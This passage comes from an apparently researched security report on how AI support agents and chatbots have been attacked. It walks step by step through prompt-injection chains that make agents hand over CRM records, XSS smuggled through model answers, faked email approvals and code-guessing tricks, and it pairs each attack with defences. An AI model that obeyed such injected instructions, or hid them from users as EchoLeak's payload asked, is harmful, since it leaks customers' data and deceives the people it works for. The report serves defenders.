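In the older attacks, the outsider needed a way to read the tickets. An outsider who can get an AI agent to pass on the contents no longer needs that access, so a company that closed its help desk to outsiders after 2017 can be vulnerable again.

### How many guesses does an attacker get?

One agent required a code, sent to the customer's email, before it would change a phone number. It stopped accepting guesses after a few errors. When De Ceukelaire added a comment to the email address, the agent allowed three more attempts, because it counted errors separately for each spelling of the address even though every spelling led to the same account.

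Suppose the code has six digits, which allows 1,000,000 possibilities. If the code stays the same and the attacker never repeats a guess, the chance of success after *n* spellings is 3*n*/1,000,000. If the service issues a new code for each spelling, earlier failures don't eliminate any possibilities, and the chance is 1 − (1 − 3/1,000,000)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Spellings | Guesses | Chance if the code stays the same | Chance if each spelling brings a new code |
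|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.0003% | 0.0003% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 3% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 300,000 | 30% | 26% |
| 166,667 | 500,001 | 50% | 39% |
| 333,334 | All 1,000,000 | 100% | 63% |

Generating a new code for each attempt only slightly reduces the attacker's chance of guessing correctly, although Ayoub and De Ceukelaire say it makes the method futile. It also sends the victim a stream of emails, which might reveal the attack. The attacker needs a great many conversations, which take time. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire report that the limit reset, but not that anyone guessed a code.

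A flaw in Microsoft's login system shows that guessing on this scale can work. Researchers at the security company Oasis found that Microsoft allowed ten wrong codes per session but did not limit the number of sessions, according to The Hacker News (2024). Each code was valid for about three minutes, which gave the researchers a 3% chance of guessing it, SecurityWeek reports. That corresponds to about 30,000 guesses. Over 24 codes, or about 70 minutes, their chance of guessing at least one was 1 − 0.97<sup>24</sup>, or about 52%. The researchers report in an article published by the Cloud Security Alliance that they succeeded several times. Microsoft fixed the flaw in October 2024 by adding a much stricter limit.

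If the service counts failed guesses per account, an attacker can't get more guesses by changing the spelling or starting a new session. The attacker's chance stays at three in a million. Even if the service allowed three more guesses every day, the chance over a year would be only about 0.1%. But a stranger can lock customers out by guessing wrongly on purpose. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US government's standards institute, require a limit on failed password attempts per account.

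### Phone systems that trust the caller's number

An attacker who runs out of guesses in a chat can sometimes continue by phone, where a separate system may keep its own count of guesses or reset it with each call. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe three common ways automated phone lines verify callers.

Some support agents compare the caller's number with the one on the account. Callers can forge the number displayed, so a match is weak evidence of who is calling. Calling the customer back on the registered number would be a better check, because forging a number does not redirect calls made to it.

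Other phone lines ask for a booking reference, a billing postcode or the last four digits of a US Social Security number. De Ceukelaire took over an account by trying some of the 10,000 possible four-digit combinations. At three guesses a call, an attacker would have an even chance of success after 1,667 calls. A six-digit code would take 100 times as many. A limit on guesses per account, counted across all calls, would have stopped him.

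The remaining method is to email the customer a code and ask the caller to read it out. This can fail if the code is easy to guess or stays valid from one call to the next. Again, the company needs to keep a single count of failed attempts on the account across chat, email and phone.

An ordinary phone menu would have these weaknesses too, but language models add others. *For Prompt Injection, Press 1*, Zhang's poster at DEF CON 34, describes voice agents that answer phones at doctors' offices and IT help desks. Speech recognition turns the caller's words into text for the model, so a caller can attempt a prompt injection by speaking it.

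### Showing the reviewer a different message

In BodySnatcher, the attack on ServiceNow, the attacker answered the agent's requests for approval. Having an employee approve the agent's actions avoids that problem, but an attacker can still deceive the employee.

An email can contain a formatted version and a plain-text version of its message, and the two don't have to match. The employee's mail program displays the formatted version, perhaps an ordinary request for a password reset, while the agent reads the plain text, which contains an instruction. An attacker can also put invisible text in the formatted version. Or the email can load an image from the attacker's server, which sends a harmless picture to the employee and a different one to the agent.

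The company can prevent this by giving the agent and the employee who approves its actions the same material. It would convert each email once into the text a person would see, save a single copy of every image, and pass only that text and those copies to the agent. The approval screen should also state the action, such as the amount and recipient of a payment, so the employee does not have to infer it from the email.

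An attacker can use quoted text to fake an approval. When people reply to an email, their mail program usually copies the earlier messages below the reply and marks each copied line. Some help-desk software uses these marks to split the email into separate messages from each person. An attacker can type a whole exchange into one email, including a quoted "reply" in which the support team agrees to a refund. The software then shows that reply as a message from the company, and the agent pays the refund ($4,200 in Ayoub and De Ceukelaire's example) because it treats the message as a colleague's approval. The agent should look for approvals in the company's own records, which customers cannot write to, and ignore any that appear in an email.

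De Ceukelaire's other findings also relied on agents treating an outsider's text as the company's own, or as part of an existing conversation.

| What the attacker does | What goes wrong | Check that would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Posts an invented discount code on the company's forum | The agent's search tool indexes the comment with the official help pages, and the agent cites it | Index only pages written by staff, or label forum posts as unverified |
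| Registers a username that gives their profile the address of a standard website file | The search tool reads the profile automatically as company content | Reserve those names |
| Uploads a data file as a profile picture and enters its location where the agent expects an offer number | The agent reads the file as a genuine offer | Accept only valid offer numbers |
| Sends one email to a long run of ticket addresses | The instruction lands in strangers' conversations, and the agent sends out summaries of them | Accept messages only from verified participants in the ticket |

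## How has customer data leaked from support chatbots and the companies behind them?

A forged email usually gets an attacker the records of one customer. An attacker can reach many customers' records at once in four ways: getting an agent to hand them over, making a chat page run malicious code, finding chat logs that a company has left public, or breaking into the company that supplies the chatbot. The largest theft described below came in August 2025 through Salesloft, the maker of a sales chatbot called Drift. The thieves used stolen access tokens and did not have to trick a model.

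### Agents that hand over records

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building agents without writing code. One of Microsoft's showcase examples was a customer-service agent built by the consulting firm McKinsey. It read incoming emails, looked up missing details in company databases and forwarded each request to the right employee. *A Copilot Studio Story* (Sharbat, 2025) explains that this agent inspired Zenity to study how such agents can go wrong.

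Zenity built a smaller copy of the agent and connected it to Salesforce, a widely used customer relationship management (CRM) system in which companies keep their contacts, sales and support requests. Anyone could start the agent by writing to its inbox. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes the attack.

1. The attacker emails the agent an injection that makes it reply with the names of its tools and of the files it consults.
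2. A second email asks for one of those files by name. The agent sends back the whole file.
3. A third email tells the agent how to use its Salesforce lookup tool. The agent retrieves customer records and emails them to the attacker.

No employee had to open or approve anything. The file in the copy had only about ten rows, but Zenity found the agent could send about 100 at a time. The last reply contained dozens of customer records, as many as would fit in one email.

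Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, reports that the agent "leaked entire CRM databases". Zenity's account supports a narrower claim. The agent leaked complete records, but an attacker would have needed many emails to copy a large database. Zenity attacked its own copy of the agent, so McKinsey lost no data. Office 365 IT Pros is instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports, which it says are often overhyped, but its *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) calls this one sobering.

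Zenity reported the flaw on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, fixed it on 24 April and paid $8,000. The attack no longer worked by August, when Mitchell (2025) described it to the customer-service industry in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*. According to Zenity Labs, the fix seems to be mainly a filter that recognizes injections, and other wordings could still get past it.

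Zenity advises companies to let only listed addresses start an agent. That works for an agent that serves a few colleagues, but not for a customer-service agent, which has to answer strangers. A customer-service agent needs a limit on lookups, which the lamp shop's agent lacked.

Salesforce Ben reports that more than 3,000 deployed Copilot Studio agents were at risk of revealing their internal tools, the first step in Zenity's attack. An attacker would still have to get an agent to use those tools, and some agents have no access to customer records, so the number does not measure how many companies could have lost data.

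A support assistant can reveal this kind of information even if it refuses direct questions. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026), published on 26 November, describes a test of a customer's assistant by the security company Quarkslab. The assistant refused about 130 attempts, but when El Yadini asked for a different output format, it included its tool calls and the internal documents it had retrieved. Its rules made it reject suspicious questions, but nothing checked its answers. El Yadini recommends filtering the output and does not blame LangChain, the library the assistant used.

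An agent that can change records can also cost a company money. In December 2025, Tenable tested a travel-booking agent built in Copilot Studio and got it to leak data and cut the price of a trip from $1,000 a night to $0.

#### ForcedLeak

In Zenity's attack, the agent emailed the data to the attacker. ForcedLeak, a flaw the security company Noma found in Salesforce's own agent-building product, Agentforce, let an attacker extract data through an image instead. A Salesforce feature called Web-to-Lead saves each submission to a company's online contact form as a "lead", a record of a possible customer. Willison (2025) summarizes how an attacker could abuse this.

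1. A stranger fills in the form and includes instructions for the agent. Salesforce stores them in the new lead.
2. An employee asks Agentforce about that lead. The model reads the instructions and looks up the email addresses of the company's leads.
3. The data leaves through an image in the model's answer, as in EchoLeak.

Salesforce's content security policy should have blocked the image, but one of its approved domains had expired and was for sale, and Noma registered it. Salesforce could have prevented this by checking who still owned each approved domain. The EchoLeak attack instead required finding an approved service that would forward the researchers' request.

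The Hacker News (2025) reports that the ForcedLeak flaw scored 9.4 for severity and affected every organization that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on. The flaw was demonstrated, but no theft is known. Noma reported it on 28 July 2025 and published its findings on 25 September. By 8 September, Salesforce had regained control of the domain and restricted Agentforce to a list of trusted web addresses, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Hackread also relays advice to search existing leads for unusual submissions, since an instruction in a lead can stay in the database until an employee asks about that lead.

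The list of trusted web addresses did not cover email. In April 2026, the security company Capsule described PipeLeak, an attack that again used a public lead form to give instructions to an Agentforce agent. The agent retrieved customer data and emailed it out. Claw Times reports that Capsule found no limit on how much data could leave this way, and that Salesforce had not issued a CVE number or a public advisory when Capsule published. Capsule also found a similar flaw in Copilot Studio, ShareLeak, which received a CVE number.

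The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes these two flaws as "exploited in practice" and therefore classes them as an incident. But the entry relies on an AI-generated summary, and other reports describe tests by researchers, so both flaws are better counted as demonstrated in tests than as exploited in attacks.

### Chat pages that run an attacker's code

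A web page is written in HTML, which tells the browser what to display and can also contain programs for it to run. If a website copies a stranger's text into a page unchanged, the stranger can include a program that will run in the browser of anyone who opens the page. This old flaw is called cross-site scripting, or XSS. Programmers prevent it by converting the characters that mark HTML commands into harmless text. With a chatbot, they have to do this for the model's answers as well as for what customers type.

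The computer maker Lenovo overlooked a flaw in Lena, its website's chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) explains how Cybernews researchers could steal a session cookie, a credential that a browser presents after login so the user does not have to re-enter the password.

1. The attacker asks about a laptop and, in the same message, tells Lena to write the answer in HTML that includes a hidden command.
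2. Lena complies, and Lenovo's server saves the answer in the chat history.
3. The attacker asks to speak to a person. A support employee opens the conversation, and the employee's browser runs the command.
4. The command sends the employee's session cookie to the attacker, who can use it to enter the support system as that employee.

The attack did not require Lena to have access to customer records, because the attacker could use the employee's access, so limiting the model's tools would not have helped. If the site had treated the model's answer as plain text, it would have displayed the command without running it.

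Cybernews says an intruder could have read other customers' active chats and possibly past ones, but it doesn't report logging in as an employee. It also suggests that an attacker might have installed programs on Lenovo's computers or moved further into the network, though its researchers did not try this. The stolen cookies are still good evidence of the flaw itself.

Adversa AI's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Incident* (2025) says the flaw in Lenovo's chatbot was discovered on 22 July and fixed in August. Lenovo told Cybernews that it had fixed the flaw without putting customers at risk. SC Media reports that Cybernews later found the same kind of flaw in Yellow.ai's chatbot. An attacker could have used a conversation with a human agent to get into the support system there too.

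#### Code in a bank payment

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a similar flaw in the chatbot at the security company's own bank. Customers could ask the chatbot about their transactions and have it add payees. Its answers could contain working HTML, and the page had no content security policy.

To attack someone else, the researchers put text into that person's chat through the reference line of a bank transfer, which the sender fills in and the recipient's chatbot reads. European transfers do not allow the characters needed to write HTML, so the researchers encoded those characters and had the model decode them. An ordinary banking page would have shown the encoded reference as text.

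The payment reference line holds only 140 characters, so they split the code between two payments of one cent each. When the recipient asked the chatbot to list the month's transactions, the code ran in the recipient's logged-in banking session. In the test it retrieved only the recipient's email address. It could have sent the bank any request the session allowed, and only a second identity check could have stopped it from emptying the account.

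The demonstration required slightly more intervention than this suggests, because the researchers repeated some of the instructions in the customer's question. They were using a real bank and did not want to send it a long series of suspicious payments. They also showed the attack with an invoice containing invisible white text. A customer who uploaded it and asked the chatbot to add the payee would have triggered the code.

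The company reported the flaw on 13 July 2026. The bank initially thought that customers could use it only against themselves, but fixed it on 15 July by converting the chatbot's output to harmless text. The chatbot had automatically forwarded one test conversation to a human employee. If the code also ran for the employee, an attacker could have reached the bank's support system, as at Lenovo, but the researchers did not test this.

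#### A shopping assistant that fetched outside pages

In July 2026, the security company Rein reported a five-step exploit chain against a large retailer's AI shopping assistant. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026), the chain started with a feature that compares products by fetching pages from outside websites. It also used a publicly reachable interface for the retailer's mobile app and led to actions on the retailer's internal systems.

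The attack chains at Lenovo and the bank ended in a person's browser, so converting the chatbot's output to plain text was enough to stop them. At the retailer, the assistant sent requests to the company's own servers. Making its answers safe to display would not have protected those servers, which needed to check each request. Rein demonstrated the attack chain but did not name the retailer, so outsiders cannot judge how many customers' records the attack could have reached.

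### Records left open

Support chatbots also create a new store of personal data, because companies keep the conversations. Jeremiah Fowler, a researcher who looks for unprotected databases, found three linked to an AI assistant used by Sears Home Services, an American appliance repair company. The assistant, Samantha, handled chats and phone calls about repair appointments. Anyone with the address could open the databases without a password.

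Fowler (2026), in *Department stores and online retailers exposed in AI chatbot logs*, gives the following counts.

| Contents | Files | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Text transcripts of chats about appointments | 2,116,011 | Not given |
| Spreadsheets and audio from scheduling | 207,381 | 415.2 GB |
| Recordings of phone calls and their transcripts | 1,442,577 | 3.9 TB |

The files total 3,765,969, which Fowler gives as 3.7 million. The file count does not show how many customers or conversations were involved. A phone call could produce both a recording and a transcript, and the entry of about 1.4 million files includes both, so there may have been fewer calls than that. But a single file contained 54,359 complete chats. One customer could also have contacted Sears several times. Fowler does not estimate how many people were affected.

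The files dated from 2024 to 2026 and included names, home addresses, email addresses, some phone numbers, and details of appliances and appointments. A criminal who knows when someone's washing machine is due for repair can make a convincing phone call. Some recordings had nothing to do with repairs, because the assistant kept recording for up to four hours when customers forgot to hang up. Fowler heard private conversations in these recordings. A company cannot replace leaked conversations or voices the way it can replace passwords.

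Fowler notified Transformco, which owns Sears Home Services, and the databases were closed to the public the next day. He does not know how long they had been open, whether Sears or a contractor managed them, or whether anyone else had found them. No theft has been proven. Fowler looked at only a limited sample, but every file in it mentioned Sears Home Services. He says his warnings about voice cloning are hypothetical.

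McHire, a hiring chatbot from Paradox.ai, had a login, but in 2025 researchers showed that weak passwords and guessable record numbers undermined it. If a system numbers its records in order, a logged-in user can change the number in a request and see the next applicant's record. Random numbers make guessing harder, but the permission check that the payroll agent lacked is a more dependable fix.

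Small shops can have this problem through software they did not write. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15241* (2026), published on 2 August, describes a flaw in a chatbot plug-in for WooCommerce, a popular program for running online shops. Before version 4.8.4, the plug-in did not check who was making one type of request, so a stranger could use the shop's key for an outside service at the shop's expense. If the owner had turned on an optional feature, the stranger could also read the material that the chatbot searched for its answers, which might be just public help pages or might be internal documents.

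### The theft through Salesloft Drift

Drift is a chat window that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, acquired it in 2024. Companies typically connect Drift to other systems, such as Salesforce, to keep track of their dealings with customers, according to The Record.

Suppose the lamp shop starts selling to hotels and adds Drift to its website. When a hotel manager writes, the salespeople want to know whether the hotel has bought lamps before, and they want the chat to appear in their customer records. So the shop's administrator gives Drift an OAuth token for Salesforce, which Drift keeps on its own servers along with its other customers' tokens. Drift now has access to the shop's sales database, and the shop depends on Salesloft to protect that access.

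*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the thefts, which Google investigated, and refers to the unidentified attackers as UNC6395. Salesloft later hired Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins. The sequence below combines the findings of both investigations.

1. From March to June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows. They also explored the systems of Salesloft and Drift.
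2. They then entered Drift's area in Amazon's cloud and took the OAuth tokens that customers had given to Drift.
3. From 8 August to at least 18 August, they used the tokens to log in to customers' Salesforce systems. They counted the records and exported large amounts of data with an automated tool.
4. They searched the exported data for more credentials.

The exported records included contacts, sales opportunities, user accounts and support cases. Support cases are useful to a thief because people sometimes paste a password or key into a message when they ask for help. The attackers searched the records for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a service where companies store and analyse data. Google's investigators believe collecting credentials was the main purpose. A company that had never used Drift could therefore be at risk if it had sent a password to a supplier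 that used it.

A single token stolen from Salesloft gave the attackers access to the tokens of any organization linked to Drift, Tyler McLellan of Google told CyberScoop in *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. Two-factor login offered no protection because a program can use an OAuth token without anyone logging in. To Salesforce, the requests appeared to come from Drift, an application that each customer had approved. Salesforce says the thefts did not result from a flaw in its core platform, and Google agrees.

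#### How many companies lost data?

Austin Larsen of Google told CyberScoop that more than 700 organizations were "potentially impacted", though some reports omit "potentially". Salesforce referred at the same time to a "small number of customers". Both can be true, since 700 organizations would be a small share of Salesforce's customers. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach had affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025). That is a minimum, because other companies may have chosen not to disclose it or may still have been checking their logs.

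The attackers tried to hide the theft by deleting the jobs that had exported the data, but the logs survived, so a company could still find out what they had taken. In late August, Mandiant had not seen anyone use the stolen credentials in the cases it was investigating. That was only days after the thefts, so someone may have used them later.

Salesloft initially said that the attack affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of business accounts on Google Workspace. The attackers could reach only accounts connected to Drift. Google then advised all Drift customers to treat every token connected to the product as stolen.

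Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, which ended those thefts. Customers still had to search the stolen records for passwords and keys and replace any they found, because revoking Drift's tokens did not cancel passwords written in support cases.

#### What remains unknown about the first break-in

Mandiant traced the attack to Salesloft's GitHub account but did not publicly establish how the attackers got into it. CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had not explained this or what the attackers had done there. The attackers may have reached Drift's cloud systems through the workflows they set up in the account, since GitHub workflows can hold cloud credentials, but Salesloft has not said so.

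Drift's AI chatbot matters to this theft because it gave hundreds of companies a reason to store a powerful credential with the same supplier. The attackers didn't need to talk to the chatbot or exploit a flaw in its model, and nobody has reported that they used prompt injection.

While Drift was offline, Salesloft replaced its customers' tokens and its own passwords, improved its logging and reduced internal permissions to the minimum each task required. In March 2026, Salesloft, which had by then combined with another sales software firm, Clari, announced that it would phase out Drift in favour of a partner's AI product.

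Attackers have also broken directly into the software that stores support requests. Paganini (2026), in *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds*, reported on 1 October that intruders had stolen data from DIVD, a Dutch organization that finds security flaws and warns the people affected. The intruders used an AI agent and two previously unknown flaws in Zammad, a help-desk program. The agent gained full control of the server within seconds, then moved on to other services.

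## How common are these flaws, and how often have they done harm?

The table lists the main cases, starting with those in which attackers used the flaw. Each date is when the attack took place or, for exposures and demonstrations, when the flaw was discovered or became public.

| Product | Date | Family of flaw | Status | People or organizations affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | From April 2025 | Ordinary software errors | Exploited | No victim named |
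| Amazon Q Developer | July 2025 | Ordinary error with a token | Exploited | No customer's systems changed, according to Amazon |
| Salesloft Drift | August 2025 | Stolen tokens; first break-in unexplained | Exploited | More than 700 organizations potentially, 22 confirmed by September |
| Cline | February 2026 | Probably prompt injection, with ordinary errors | Exploited | About 4,000 downloads |
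| n8n | By March 2026 | Ordinary software error | Exploited | No victim named |
| Instagram's recovery tool | April to May 2026 | Failure to check who is asking | Exploited | Up to 20,225 people |
| Asana's MCP server | June 2025 | Failure to keep customers apart | Exposed | About 1,000 customers |
| Sears Home Services' assistant | 2026 | Ordinary error (no password) | Exposed | Unknown; 3.8 million files |
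| GitHub's MCP server | 2025 | Prompt injection | Demonstrated | None known |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | June 2025 | Prompt injection | Demonstrated | None known |
| Copilot Studio customer-service agent | August 2025 | Prompt injection | Demonstrated | None known |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | August 2025 | Prompt injection | Demonstrated | None known |
| Lenovo's Lena | August 2025 | Prompt injection and an ordinary error | Demonstrated | None known |
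| Salesforce Agentforce (ForcedLeak) | September 2025 | Prompt injection | Demonstrated | None known |
| ServiceNow (BodySnatcher) | January 2026 | Failure to check who is asking | Demonstrated | None known |
| Claude Code (stolen API key) | 2026 | Ordinary software error | Demonstrated | None known |
| Claude Code Action | June 2026 | Failure to check who is asking, and prompt injection | Demonstrated | None known |
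| Microsoft 365 Copilot (SearchLeak) | June 2026 | Prompt injection and ordinary errors | Demonstrated | None known |
| Google Dialogflow CX (Rogue Agent) | 2026 | Ordinary software error | Demonstrated | None known |

Eight of the eleven demonstrations involved prompt injection. Attackers probably got in that way in only one of the six exploited cases, Cline, where the company says the attacker installed unwanted software but took no user data. These proportions are weak evidence about such products in general, because the table contains only cases that somebody found and chose to document. To estimate how common flaws are, researchers have to examine many products without knowing in advance which are faulty.

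### Flaws in MCP servers

Raw search results can overstate the number of published flaws. He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, searched the CVE catalogue for records about MCP from January 2025 to February 2026 and got 119 results. Most were about something else, because the same three letters also appear in records about chips, the Linux kernel and industrial control systems. Removing those, along with duplicates and incomplete entries, left 24 flaws, about a fifth of the original count.

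Of the 24 flaws, 21 were rated high or critical in severity. In 18, the software failed to check its input properly, for instance when it passed outside text to the operating system as part of a command. These are ordinary software errors, and He and colleagues did not study prompt injection. They warn against reading a trend into the dates, because many records gave only the year, which makes 14 flaws appear to date from January 2025.

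*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) describes a similar search that returned 116 records. The researchers kept 35 and added more flaws from GitHub, for a total of 53 in 45 servers. Neither study can show what share of MCP servers is vulnerable, because both cover only servers with known flaws.

For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) scanned the public internet four times in July 2026 and found 640 MCP servers. Padilla ran automated attacks on 414 of them, checked the strongest results by hand and found 68 flaws worth reporting, or about one for every six servers tested.

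The study found that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, but some of these used a fixed token or key instead, so not all of them were open to everyone. In one scan, the tools on 106 of 464 servers (23%) required no credential at all. Both figures are probably too high for MCP servers in general, because Padilla left out servers that refused the first request for lack of a login.

The sample was also small and changed quickly. The scanning company Censys had estimated in May that there were more than 21,000 public MCP endpoints, so the 640 servers were about 3% of that estimate. Three days after the third scan, 193 of its 464 servers no longer responded.

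### Flaws in agent skills

A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with small programs, that an agent loads when a task needs it. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI support skills, and anyone can publish one. For *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and scanned the 31,132 that remained after filtering. Their scanner flagged 8,126 of those, or 26.1%.

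The researchers compared the scanner's results with skills they had labelled by hand. About 87% of its flags were correct, and it found about 83% of the faulty skills. If it did equally well on the full collection, roughly 1,100 of its flags were false alarms and it missed about 1,500 faulty skills. These errors nearly cancel out, so the corrected share of faulty skills would be about 27%.

Studies that define vulnerabilities differently get very different results, and this matters more than the scanner's errors. Liu and colleagues count malicious code, careless code and anything that could enable harm, such as overly broad access to files. Skills for security testing had the highest rate, 67.4%, partly because legitimate testing tools do the same things as an attacker's. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) distinguishes skills that are meant to do harm from harmless skills that have enough access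 to do it.

| What researchers counted | Skills examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skills that carry out a malicious action in at least one configuration | 473 popular skills | Most |
| Skills with any risky pattern | 31,132 | 26.1% |
| Skills with patterns that strongly suggest malice | 31,132 | 5.2% |
| Skills confirmed as malicious | 98,380 | 157 (0.16%) |

The last row comes from *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026). Such a low average can hide a serious problem at one marketplace. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco's finding that a single campaign had planted more than 800 malicious skills in the ClawHub registry, about a fifth of its total. Similarly, two accounts were responsible for 81% of the 703 malicious skills that researchers gathered for *MalSkillBench* (2026).

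When malicious skills are rare, even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms. In *MalSkillBench*, a scanner from the security company Snyk wrongly flagged 82 of 4,000 harmless skills, or about 2%. At that rate, it would flag around 2,000 harmless skills in the collection of 98,380, along with at most 157 malicious ones. A headline based on the number of flagged skills would overstate the number of malicious ones more than tenfold.

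### How many are on CISA's list?

In late September 2025, CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* contained 1,417 flaws, one of them in Langflow. By 19 August 2026, CISA had listed eleven AI-related flaws, according to *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* by Expel, which sells security monitoring. Expel's list omits an n8n flaw that CISA added on 11 March, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-68613*.

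CISA later added three relevant entries on 2 September, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026), and another in November, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026). The following tally combines these sources and is a minimum because they may have missed entries.

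| Product | What it does | Flaws listed |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Builds and runs agents | 6 |
| n8n | Builds and runs agents and workflows | 1 |
| Kestra | Runs workflows of many kinds | 1 |
| LiteLLM | Connects programs to AI models | 3 |
| Ray, MLflow and MONAI Label | Help developers train and manage models | 1 each |
| Starlette | Helps programmers build web services | 1 |
| Trivy | Scans software for security flaws | 1 |

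A strict count of orchestration tools therefore gives two products and seven flaws, or three products and eight flaws if Kestra is included. A looser definition of AI software gives nine products and sixteen flaws. No coding assistant or support chatbot appears in the tally. 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker*, which copies CISA's catalogue, does not list Anthropic, Amazon, Cline or Cursor as vendors.

CISA's catalogue is incomplete. Baines points out in *n8n Should Have More Than One CISA KEV Entry* that the listed n8n flaw requires an account, which might lead companies to dismiss it. Attackers can get around that requirement with CVE-2026-21858, the file-reading flaw, which CISA had not listed despite what Baines calls strong evidence of attacks. His employer, VulnCheck, offers a competing list for free and sells more detailed data on exploited flaws, so it benefits if CISA's list looks inadequate.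 Still, VulnCheck counted twelve exploited Langflow flaws by late August, twice as many as CISA. CISA does not appear to have fewer because it defines exploitation more strictly, since it also counts attacks on decoys.

### What security companies count

VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* covers all kinds of software. In the first half of 2026, the company found the first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws. CyberScoop reports that AI products accounted for almost 6% of them, or fewer than 30. Content management systems, the programs behind many websites, accounted for nearly a third.

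Companies define AI flaws differently, so their counts vary. Expel tracks about 1,250, while Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts 6,086. Trend Micro, which sells security software, reports that 48.9% of the flaws with a severity score are rated high or critical. Nearly half of the flaws it counts have no score, so those rated high or critical make up 26.2% of the total.

The share of AI flaws with evidence of exploitation depends on which flaws are included in the total. Expel reports 4.2%, based on 33 flaws in ten tools. Its table lists 770 flaws for those tools, which would make the share 4.3%, close to the published figure. As a share of all 1,250 flaws in the table, the same 33 make up 2.6%.

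The number 33 is also doubtful. Expel counts six flaws for Langflow and exactly three for each of the other nine tools, which it profiles as a "top three", so the total may reflect how many flaws it decided to describe. Expel also accepted published attack code and forecasts of exploitation as evidence, alongside real attacks.

CISA's catalogue is a firmer basis. On 19 August, it listed nine flaws in Expel's ten tools: six in Langflow, two in LiteLLM and one in n8n.

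| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the ten tools' flaws is on CISA's list? | 9 of 770 | 1.2% |
| What share of Langflow's flaws is on it? | 6 of 121 | 5.0% |
| What share of the tools has at least one flaw on it? | 3 of 10 | 30% |

Attackers are known to have used only 1.2% of the flaws, which is useful for a security team deciding which updates to install first. The share of tools affected is more relevant to a company deciding whether to put one of them on the internet, and three in ten is worrying. That share does not apply to AI tools in general, because Expel chose these ten for their signs of exploitation.

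Expel's 4.2% is also not comparable with VulnCheck's 1.4% for software as a whole, because Expel includes flaws that nobody is known to have exploited. Comparing the two would make AI tools seem three times as likely to be attacked.

### What the counts leave out

Among the exploited cases in the first table, Instagram and Salesloft Drift have the most known victims. Neither appears in the tally of CISA's catalogue, because the catalogue includes only flaws with a CVE number. Companies often fix flaws in their own online services without requesting a number. Anthropic, Google and GitHub also did not request one for Comment and Control, the attacks on their coding agents.

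Victims may never learn of a theft, and so never report it. EchoLeak included instructions for the model not to mention the attacker's email, and Google's customers had no log of the altered file in Dialogflow CX. Some companies that do notice a theft have no duty to make it public.

How many demonstrations researchers produce depends on what they gain from them. Bug bounty programmes pay for new attacks, and security companies use them to advertise their products. Academics also favour attacks. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a systematic review, found 3.9 papers on attacks for every paper on defences. A product may therefore attract many demonstrations only because it is well known or its maker offers large bounties.

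Better searching can also lower the share of known flaws that attackers exploit. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of published flaws in all software more than doubled in 2026, as AI agents became better at finding them. If the number of known flaws doubles and the number of exploited ones rises by half, the exploited share falls by a quarter even though attackers are using more flaws. This may explain part of the fall in the exploited share that VulnCheck reports, from 1.9% to 1.4% in a year.

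Finally, incidents labelled "AI" can have ordinary causes. The thieves in the Drift case used stolen tokens, and Meta blames a missing comparison of email addresses. Expel counts a flaw in Trivy, a general security scanner, among its eleven AI entries. The label can also make a theory seem more certain than it is. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* describes the Cline case as one chain from the injected issue to the tampered release, qualified by "reportedly", although nobody has confirmed how the attacker got the token. The database also groups similar events under the first one reported, so its incident count can't be used as a count of attacks.

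### Is the danger overstated or understated?

The threat from prompt injection may be overstated. Researchers have shown repeatedly since 2023 that it can steal data, but none of the cases above is a confirmed theft of customer data by that method. The large thefts and account takeovers used stolen tokens or a missing check, and the attacks on orchestration servers mostly exploited types of programming error that have been known for decades. Criminals may have easier options than prompt injection, since a stolen token works every time and a model may ignore an injected instruction. Axios also reports that many widely reported incidents at AI companies involved agents that behaved in unintended ways during tests, rather than hacked agents.

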